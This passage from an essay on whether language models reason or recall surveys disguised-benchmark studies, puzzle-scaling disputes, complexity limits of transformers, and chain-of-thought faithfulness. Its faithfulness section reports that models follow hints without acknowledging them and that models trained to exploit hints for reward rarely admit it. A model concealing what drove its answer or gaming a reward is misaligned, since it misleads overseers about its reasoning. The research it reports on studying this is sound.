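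The agents also took more actions to solve the disguised tasks. DeepSeek's model averaged 100 actions per task instead of 46, and it used over 80% of the additional actions to navigate the code. In one Django task, Django was overwriting a programmer's method with one it generates. With the familiar names, the agent searched the right folder almost at once and finished in 37 actions. It needed 217 actions with the new names, but submitted the same patch. It could no longer use its knowledge of where Django keeps things, but it could find them by searching.

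This makes it hard to interpret the drop as evidence of memorized answers. Somebody who had worked on Django for ten years would also be slower if every name changed overnight, and might give up on some bugs. A name like `LedgerSuite` can also mislead, because it suggests accounting when the class deals with database queries.

Chen and colleagues tried to show that the disguise doesn't itself make the tasks harder. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that date from after its release, so it couldn't have seen them. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15. With numbers this small, chance could easily hide a loss of four or five tasks, so the control supports their interpretation only weakly. Running it on several models and a few hundred new tasks would be much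 more informative.

### New inputs for old tests

RepoReason and *RepoReasoner*, the benchmarks in which models predict a value in a unit test, also changed the inputs, so a remembered value is usually wrong. Li and colleagues report the effect for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which got 73.2% of the original tests right and 61.0% of the altered ones. It kept about five-sixths of its accuracy, even though the originals had been on the web for years.

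The loss of 12.2 points is probably not all due to memory. Besides new names and constants, the altered tests had a different layout and no comments. Some of the new answers, such as arctan(2/3) for the SymPy equation, are also less familiar numbers.

Li and colleagues also give a memorization rate of 10.71%, the share of tests that the model got right in the original version and wrong in the altered one. This rate can't refer to the same tests as the two accuracies, because accuracy dropped by 12.2 points, and the drop can't be larger than the share of tests that went from right to wrong. Any tests that went from wrong to right would make the drop smaller. The rate wouldn't be a pure measure of memory anyway, because a model that is right about two-thirds of the time will sometimes get the original right and the altered version wrong by chance.

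*RepoReasoner* reports results for seven models. Its rewritten tests keep the same code and change only the inputs and the expected result. The table shows the percentage of values that the models predicted correctly in one attempt. The models had the relevant files, except in the last column, where they had files picked by a text search.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Drop in points | Drop with searched files |
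|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6 | 58.8 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 62.4 | 58.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 45.9 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8 | 42.0 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

With the relevant files in the prompt, every model lost accuracy when the problem was changed, but each kept at least 83% of its original accuracy. With poorer files, the drops almost disappear (last column). This casts doubt on *RepoReasoner*'s explanation that the losses come from memorization. A remembered answer doesn't depend on which files are in the prompt, so memory should help at least as much when the files are poor, and changing the problem should lower accuracy at least as much.

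Added difficulty is a better explanation. The tool that rewrote the tests had instructions to design a more complex case, with edge cases and other data types. In one rewritten test, the input to a checking function contains invalid attributes, which the models tended to overlook. That input leads to a different part of the function than the original did, so the rewrite changed more than the test's values. A model with the right files can solve the original by following the normal path and still miss the exception in the new version, while a model with the wrong files may be unable to solve either.

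The two models that DeepSeek trained to reason, R1 and its distilled version, lost 4.1 and 3.0 points. The distilled model scored 4 points below Qwen-2.5-14B, a non-reasoning relative, on the original tests and 1.8 points above it on the changed ones. This is weak evidence that reasoning training makes a model depend less on memory, because Gemini without thinking lost only 4.0 points, and a lead of 1.8 points on 858 tests is small enough to be chance. But the reversal does show that the distilled model's poor result on the original tests, which counted against reasoning training, was not stable.

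### Altered sums and longer puzzles

Researchers were altering problems outside code well before o3. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%, while the worst-affected small model's accuracy fell by about 9 points.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. o1-preview, the early version of o1, lost 17.5 points on problems like this, and the weakest model lost about 65. A remembered answer would still be correct after the remark was added, so these drops are better evidence of how easily the models were distracted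 than of whether they relied on memory.

A problem can also be on the web without affecting a score much. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test on reading scientific charts, were in its training data. It then altered 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

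The best-known dispute is about puzzles that grow in size while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked models to list every move. They compared reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with non-reasoning versions where these existed.

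The reasoning models had no advantage on small puzzles but were clearly better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before this collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that memory partly explained which puzzles a model could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11. The researchers suggested that the web has few worked examples of the river crossing with more than two pairs. But the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas the river crossing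 has dead ends that the solver has to foresee.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen pointed out that the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that the Apple researchers had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their output limit, and noted that some had said they were cutting the list of moves short. When asked for a program that prints the moves, models wrote a correct one for 15 discs. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about the river crossing is right.

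The objection about output limits is only partly right. At roughly 10 tokens a move, solving the puzzle with 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But the models were already failing at 10 discs, which would take only about 10,000 tokens and fit easily.

Accumulated errors explain more, as they do on long causal chains. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of completing the puzzle with five discs, 8% with eight and practically zero with ten. Accuracy would collapse even though the model's skill at a single move stayed the same. This is still a limit for programmers, because a model that has to follow a loop through a thousand steps without running the code will make a mistake somewhere.

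Later reruns gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of output length. The models still failed at around eight discs, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved a much larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with 20 discs and over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1-mini the procedure and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers. The surrounding program made the system reliable when the model alone was not, much as compilers and tests do in a large code rewrite.

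Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small networks from scratch so that they knew what was in the training data. The networks learned to transform short strings of letters in steps. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ, and another shifts the positions of the letters. A network trained on one pair of operations applied that pair perfectly to new strings. A network trained on every combination except the first operation twice in a row gave the right answer in 0.01% of cases when tested on that combination. Some of its written steps looked sensible even though the answer was wrong.

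Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data. That is a fair description of their networks, which had four layers and were trained only on a handful of letter operations. Such narrow training did little to make them learn each operation as a separate, reusable part. The network that Wu and colleagues trained on variable assignments was also small, but it learned a general procedure after much more varied training. Large models are trained on millions of kinds of problem. They may well fail in the same way on sufficiently unfamiliar problems, but these experiments don't show how unfamiliar the problems would have to be.

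### Proofs that nobody had written

When a known problem is changed, we still can't tell how much the model remembers of the original. An unsolved problem avoids this difficulty because there is no finished answer to remember. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) accompanied the proof, as did a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

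On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem found by one of its internal Claude models. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*). The problem concerns operators, which send each point of a space to a point in the same space while preserving sums and multiples. A subspace, such as a plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this also holds in a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that has lengths and angles but infinitely many dimensions. Claude constructed an operator on a Hilbert space that has no such invariant subspace.

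Mathematicians had built operators with no invariant subspace decades earlier in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. A model could have recalled one of those constructions and presented it as an answer to the harder question about Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rules this out, because the statement in Lean is about Hilbert spaces and three separate proof-checking programs accept the proof. Recalling the literature on Hilbert spaces would have led a model toward the wrong answer, because preprints by Per Enflo and Charles Neville in 2023 had argued that every operator on them does have an invariant subspace.

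In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had worked on with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. The proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, since Alpöge worked on it too, but Claude could not have already read it somewhere.

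The models were trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and they surely still used remembered techniques, as human mathematicians do. Calling the result interpolation would stretch the word to cover most published research, so it would no longer distinguish models from people.

Rothschild's definition requires a system to do more than memorize and to make reasonably good inferences across many subjects. These proofs meet the first requirement but don't by themselves establish the second. They also meet Kempt and Lavie's standard, under which it is enough to solve a problem or produce new information by one's own capacity.

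The model very likely reasoned in the sense of adaptive search. It is hard to imagine reaching a proof like this in a fixed number of steps, none of which used the results of earlier ones. But a finished proof doesn't show the search that led to it, and part of that search may have happened outside the model, in a program that ran many attempts and kept those that Lean accepted.

The same uncertainty applies to Højer's conditions. Lean guarantees that each step of the final proof is valid, whereas Højer asks how likely the model is to draw a valid conclusion, and whether rewording the problem changes that likelihood. A model that produced one correct proof after a thousand bad ones would have failed that standard most of the time.

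A correct proof doesn't show that the model took its premises to support the conclusion, so it doesn't settle whether the model meets Boghossian's taking condition. The proofs also don't show whether the network contains the general logical rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, because only experiments on its internal states could establish that. They do make simple association less plausible, because a link between a symptom and a repair can form only if the two have occurred together, and nobody had ever written down the invariant subspace problem alongside this operator.

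In code, the nearest equivalent of an unsolved problem is a bug that nobody has reported. The logoff bug that o3 found in ksmbd was one, though finding it required four functions' worth of context, not a new mathematical idea. Tests built from private code, or from bugs newer than the model, would provide more such cases, but test developers would have to keep replacing them as new models were trained on the old ones.

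## What writing out steps lets a model compute

When a model can't recall an answer, it has to compute one. If a network with 60 layers answers immediately, its calculation can pass through only 60 layers before the first token of the answer. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of working, the calculation can pass through as many as 300,000. This would be true even if nobody could understand the text.

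### Circuits and Turing machines

Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each take some bits and output 0 or 1. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from the input to the output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. These gates can take any number of inputs, and each computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which is 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1.

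A network of fixed depth can still do some computations that a program does one step at a time. A TC⁰ circuit, for example, can add n numbers because it can add them in parallel. In the faulty shop program, a basket of a hundred prices had a simulation depth of 307, but most of those steps were additions that a network could do in parallel.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps changes which problems a transformer can solve. It builds on an earlier result that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is because each layer mostly takes weighted averages over the text, which a few levels of gates can do, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text.

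| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, and perhaps more |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n |

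A trace of only log₂ n steps, or about 17 for an input of 100,000 tokens, adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that it would help solve. With about n² steps, a transformer can determine whether a path of arrows in a network leads from one point to another. Programmers face this problem when they ask whether a call to one function can ever lead to a call to another. A transformer that answers immediately can't solve it for networks of every size, unless some complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal.

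The results about longer traces come from simulating a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and a tape of cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves left or right. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate t(n) steps of such a machine by writing t(n) tokens. Each token records the new state, the symbol the machine wrote, and the direction it moved.

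To take the next step, the network needs the contents of the current cell. It can compute its position from all the earlier moves, then find the last token that wrote to that cell. But attention averages the moves instead of summing them, so cell 3 appears as 0.3 after ten steps and as 0.1 after thirty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also giving the network 1/i, where i is the number of steps so far. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.033) point in the same direction, so the network can match them to the same cell by rescaling them to the same length.

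The proof assumes an idealized network. Each attention head divides its attention evenly among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, whereas real attention gives every token at least a little weight. The network also rescales its numbers in a slightly unusual way, needs more digits for them as the text gets longer, and has an unlimited context window. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result with ordinary attention and low precision, but the network needs more layers and more width as the computation gets longer.

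Above all, the theorem establishes that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show that training would find them, or that any existing model has them.

### Five variables and a list of swaps

This program gives five variables the values 1 to 5 and then swaps pairs of them:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b = b, a      # 2 1 3 4 5
b, c = c, b      # 2 3 1 4 5
a, d = d, a      # 4 3 1 2 5
c, e = e, c      # 4 3 5 2 1
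```

The comments show the values of `a` to `e` after each swap. The value 1 starts in `a` and ends in `e`. The order of the swaps matters, unlike the order of additions. Swapping `b` and `c` before `a` and `b` would make the first three values 3 1 2 instead of 2 3 1.

A model can solve the problem for n swaps by writing one line of values per swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the work per line stays about the same however long the program is. The values have only 120 possible arrangements, so this is a case of the machine with a fixed number of states.

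Without written lines, the network would have to combine all n swaps within its fixed number of layers. A 1989 result by David Barrington suggests that this is impossible for arbitrary n. He proved that tracking rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth is proportional to log n and whose gates have at most two inputs each.

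The proof turns any such circuit into a list of rearrangements. Each gate becomes a section of the list. If the gate outputs 0, its section leaves all five items where they were, and if it outputs 1, the section moves them around in a cycle. Suppose that the two inputs of an AND gate have sections that produce the cycles P and Q when those inputs are 1. The section for the AND gate is then

P Q P⁻¹ Q⁻¹

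where P⁻¹ undoes P and Q⁻¹ undoes Q. If the first input is 0, both P and P⁻¹ do nothing, and Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The same happens the other way round if the second input is 0. If both are 1, the result is another cycle through all five items, as long as P and Q are well chosen. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times longer. A circuit of depth c log₂ n therefore becomes a list of at most n²ᶜ rearrangements, and a few swaps are enough for each of them.

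A transformer of fixed depth that could track five variables through any number of swaps could therefore solve every problem in NC¹. But such a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰, so the two classes would have to be equal. If they differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track all five variables for every n. The same is true of finding where a single value ends up, because Barrington's cycles move all five items.

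Five is the smallest number of items for which this works. With four items, repeating the pattern P Q P⁻¹ Q⁻¹ eventually leaves every item where it started. A result that Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) implies that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can track four variables through any number of swaps.

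More layers would also solve the problem. Lee (2026) notes in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* that combining the rearrangements in parallel gives the same result as combining them one at a time. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps would be enough. A model with dozens of layers might handle thousands of swaps in a single pass, if it had learned to use its layers this way.

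### Whether the two classes differ

The result about swaps depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved by November 2026. Petty and colleagues still treat it as an assumption, and *Applicative theories can count* (2026) lists it as an open problem.

It was reasonable to check, because AI systems settled several old questions in the field that autumn. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses two of them. Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, and they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that some logical puzzles take exponential time to solve. Neither result separates TC⁰ from NC¹, but the second shows that researchers can be wrong about an assumption they have relied on for years. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP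 from 97% to 95% because of it, then raised it to 96% after the VP and VNP result.

Transformers that answer immediately are limited to TC⁰ whether or not this assumption holds. If the two classes turned out to be equal, fixed-depth circuits could track the swaps, but that wouldn't prove a transformer could.

### What models do with the swaps

Lee tested a language model with 27 billion parameters on lists of rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it gave the correct final arrangement for 3 of 100 lists of two rearrangements. When it wrote out the steps, it got 96 of 100 right. It made no mistakes on lists of 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements when writing out the steps, but it got every step right on only 6 of 8 lists of 128 and 1 of 4 lists of 256.

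This is good evidence that writing out steps helps, but the theorem doesn't explain why the model failed at two rearrangements. A large network has far more layers than it needs to combine two. The model usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer, so it had probably never learned to combine two in one pass. Lee also warns that a theorem about inputs of every length doesn't establish what causes errors on short ones.

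In another test, Lee gave ten models documents about five people who keep swapping rooms. This is the same problem as tracking the variables, with people instead of names in a program. At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning, without running code. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four solved none.

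Sonnet 5.5's traces grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, as one would expect if it tracked them one at a time. Its median trace was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 24 tokens per swap for 100 swaps and 16 per swap for 1,000, so it may have found a shorter notation or combined some of the swaps.

Errors also accumulate, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. To get nine out of ten documents with 1,000 swaps right, a model that never catches its own mistakes can make only about one error in every 9,500 swaps. Nemotron-3-Ultra, one of the models that solved none, reached its output limit of 32,768 tokens every time before giving an answer.

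Lee then asked seven of the models only to list who had swapped with whom, and had a small program combine the swaps. This way, all seven solved every document, including the four models that had solved none of the longest ones alone. Those four could read each swap correctly but had failed to combine all 1,000. There were only five documents per length, but a change from none correct to all five is unlikely to be due to chance. The text had such a fixed format that a simple text-matching rule could extract the swaps without a model, and the program solved a document of 1,000 swaps in less than a millisecond.

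### Harder and easier kinds of assignment

Programs rarely swap five variables a thousand times. Petty and colleagues therefore divide the tracking of variables into four levels:

| Kind of change | Example in code |
|---|---|
| A variable gets one value and keeps it | `let x = 4` |
| A later value replaces an earlier one | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` |
| The new value depends on the variable's own old value | `x = x + 5` |
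| The new value comes from another variable, as in a swap | `x = y` |

In their tests, Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, accuracy dropped sharply as the lists got longer and was close to zero on the hardest problems. In theory, a fixed number of layers should be enough for the third kind if the values stay within a fixed range, so the models fell well short of what their architecture allows.

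Lee's results on the same benchmark show that an output limit can easily look like a lack of ability. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 long problems of the third kind and ran out of tokens on the other 13. But the limit doesn't explain GPT-6 Sol's failures on long problems of the fourth kind. It solved none of 30, although it reached the limit on only four. With a limit four times as high and more reasoning effort, it solved one. When it could write and run a program instead, it solved 27.

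Writing out steps lets a model do a long calculation, but only if it writes enough of them and gets them right. The scores alone don't show whether GPT-6 Sol skipped changes or tracked them incorrectly.

### Rows of dots

Extra tokens may not need to mean anything if they help by giving the network more computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero modulo 10. The transformers solved hard cases when a row of identical dots separated the question from the answer, but not when they had to answer immediately.

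A list of 12 items contains 220 groups of three. A network can use the positions of the dots as extra workspace to check many groups at once, because no check depends on the result of another. Searching for any two functions that write to the same variable has a similar structure.

Dots can't replace the lines of values in the swap problem, though. Every dot is the same and known in advance, so a dot can't record where a value has moved. The computer could process all the dots in parallel, so they make the computation wider but not deeper. As long as the number of dots grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such row of dots lets it track five variables through every list of swaps.

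It was also hard to teach the networks to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to train them with examples of suitable worked steps, because ordinary step-by-step solutions didn't teach them to use the dots for computation. This made it doubtful that a model trained on normal text would learn to do so by itself.

There is some evidence that newer large models can use meaningless filler text to improve their answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, had models answer maths problems without writing out any steps, but with meaningless text, such as a series of numbers, before the answer. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 45% to 51%. The gain is small, but it can't have come from the meaning of the text. It also partly answers the objection that such effects occur only in small networks trained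 on one artificial task.

### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) examined text that looks meaningful but may be wrong. They trained transformers to find routes through mazes, using examples that gave the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the route. A* has exact rules, so a program could check whether each written step was valid.

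The networks found more routes than networks trained on the answers alone, but they sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct route. Stechly and colleagues then trained networks on irrelevant steps taken from other mazes. These networks did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and sometimes better on new kinds of maze.

So a written procedure can improve a model's answers even if the model isn't carrying it out. The irrelevant steps may have helped by giving the network extra positions to compute in, as the dots did, or by changing what it learned about mazes during training.

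The result is hard to apply to o3, because these networks learned only about mazes and had no prior knowledge that would make a wrong step look wrong or a correct one useful. A model trained on large amounts of code and explanations has learned what usually follows a statement such as "this function returns None", so a false statement could lead it to a false conclusion. A closer test would train a large pretrained model on bugs that are each paired with a debugging trace from a different bug. If it then found bugs as well as a model trained on matching traces, the content of the traces would matter much less than it appears to.

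### The trace as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose that a chain of thought is better understood as stored state than as an explanation. The tokens carry information from one forward pass to the next. The answer depends on what the network can get from them, which may differ from what a person gets by reading them as English. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier described each written token as "a kind of recurrent state", and Nwadike and colleagues describe written steps as records of partial state.

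The swap problem shows how much the two readings can differ. Storing one of 120 arrangements takes less than 7 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry more than 16. A network could therefore represent each arrangement by a different word. "Thursday" might mean that the variables hold 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1. The trace would look like nonsense but work as well as the readable lines, as long as the network used the words consistently.

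But stored state can also be a good explanation. The ordinary lines of values in the swap program are both, since the next step uses them and a programmer can check them. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for each other, which makes them more likely to store information in a readable form. Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer doesn't add to this tendency, because it rewards any notation that leads to the right result.

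Even if the trace serves as stored state, the model may not use every line of it. When a model is debugging, the code usually remains in its context window, so the model can reread the code and ignore what it wrote earlier. Researchers can test whether a particular line of the trace matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

Højer accepts that writing steps makes a transformer more powerful but still calls the result inference. Nwadike and colleagues take the same theorems as a reason to look for reasoning in the written steps. The theorems are compatible with both views, because a Turing machine can run a theorem prover or look up replies in Block's table.

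The theorems also don't explain o3's lead over GPT-4o, since both models could write out steps. OpenAI's training changed which steps o3 writes and how many, and the theorems don't cover how well a trained model chooses its steps.

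## Whether the written steps cause the answer

Suppose a model debugging the faulty shop program writes "the discount is a percentage, but line 12 subtracts it as euros" and then names line 12. If the programmer had already said that line 12 looked suspicious, that remark may have decided the answer, and we can ask whether the trace mentions it. We can also ask whether a different written sentence would have led the model to name another line, and whether the sentence matches the computation inside the network, which may have recognized a familiar mistake before the model wrote anything.

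Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for all three questions, although the answers can differ. A trace can mention a hint and still have no effect on the answer. It can also determine the answer without mentioning the hint, if the hint influenced what the model wrote.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. That year Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

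In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models six types of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

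In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
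| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got the answer from a key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged 69.7% of these hints overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

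The rate depends heavily on the definition. It rose from 68.3% to 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B under a second method, which counted certain keywords as sufficient and sent only the unclear traces to judges. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to any one model's honesty.

Some of the unacknowledged changes may not be due to the hint, because a model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any change to the prompt. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the trace is not unfaithful. A sixth hint only reordered the options so that the wrong one came first, and 186 answers switched to it, about 3% of the runs. If the same number of the switches after the remark about an earlier conversation would have happened anyway, they would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases for that hint.

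Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the trace anyway. The gap still matters for o3, because its users saw only the answer and a summary. If a programmer suggests that the cache is at fault and o3 argues that it is, the programmer can't tell from the answer alone how much the suggestion contributed.

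### Altering one step

Hint experiments show what a trace omits, but they don't show whether the rest of it affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step of a trace, deleting everything after it and making the model continue from there. A step is load-bearing if altering it changes the answer.

Suppose a step in the trace reads "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens", and the researchers change the 12 to 27. The model can carry on as if it were still 12, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It can write something like "wait, that should be 12", which is self-correction. Or it can use the 27 and get the wrong answer, which is error propagation.

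They started with Gemma-2-9B, a small model without reasoning training, and kept only the questions it had answered correctly in at least three steps. In school maths problems, they changed a number or an operator in a step. In the other questions, they inserted a misleading statement, such as one that called a wrong option clearly correct or ruled out the right one. They altered steps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, which gave 21,238 continuations. They repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows how often the error carried through to the answer.

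| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without interference was 86.5% on the maths, 74.8% on the knowledge questions and 57.9% on the hard reasoning. The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answer depended on the written steps. On school maths it nearly always reached the right answer despite the altered step, and it pointed out the error in only 1.6% of cases.

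This comparison is flawed because the easy problems also differed from the harder ones in how they were altered. Jia and Mu therefore tried misleading statements on the school maths problems and tried changed numbers on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

| Alteration | School maths | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

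In each row, errors carried through more often on the harder task. Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to all the results. They report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation the model explains, and the kind of alteration accounts for 0.8%.

I think this overstates the case. On the hard arithmetic, results differed by 46 points depending on the kind of alteration. This arithmetic also has the highest of four difficulty levels in the statistical model, although misleading statements had less effect on it than on most of the other hard reasoning tasks. When the researchers changed numbers in two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, logical expressions and object counting, fewer than 20% of the errors carried through. A wrong number has the most effect when the next step has to calculate with it.

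The knowledge questions provide better evidence, because all 29 subjects had the same format and alterations. The rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. But a model that lacks the relevant fact may give B as its answer simply because the text confidently states that B is correct. The text would then affect the answer, but this wouldn't show that the model was reasoning through a series of steps.

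The exact rates are also uncertain. Two people labelled a random sample of the continuations and found that the error had carried through in none of the school maths cases, 15% of the knowledge cases and 24% of the hard reasoning cases. The automatic labels gave 44% for the hard reasoning cases, partly because the scoring program misread some answers. The three groups rank in the same order either way, but the differences between them are smaller with the human labels.

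### A model trained to reason

The third model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rarely followed the altered steps, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of questions. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think taught the model to check its work. That may be partly right, but this model got its reasoning habits by distillation from DeepSeek-R1 rather than directly from reinforcement learning.

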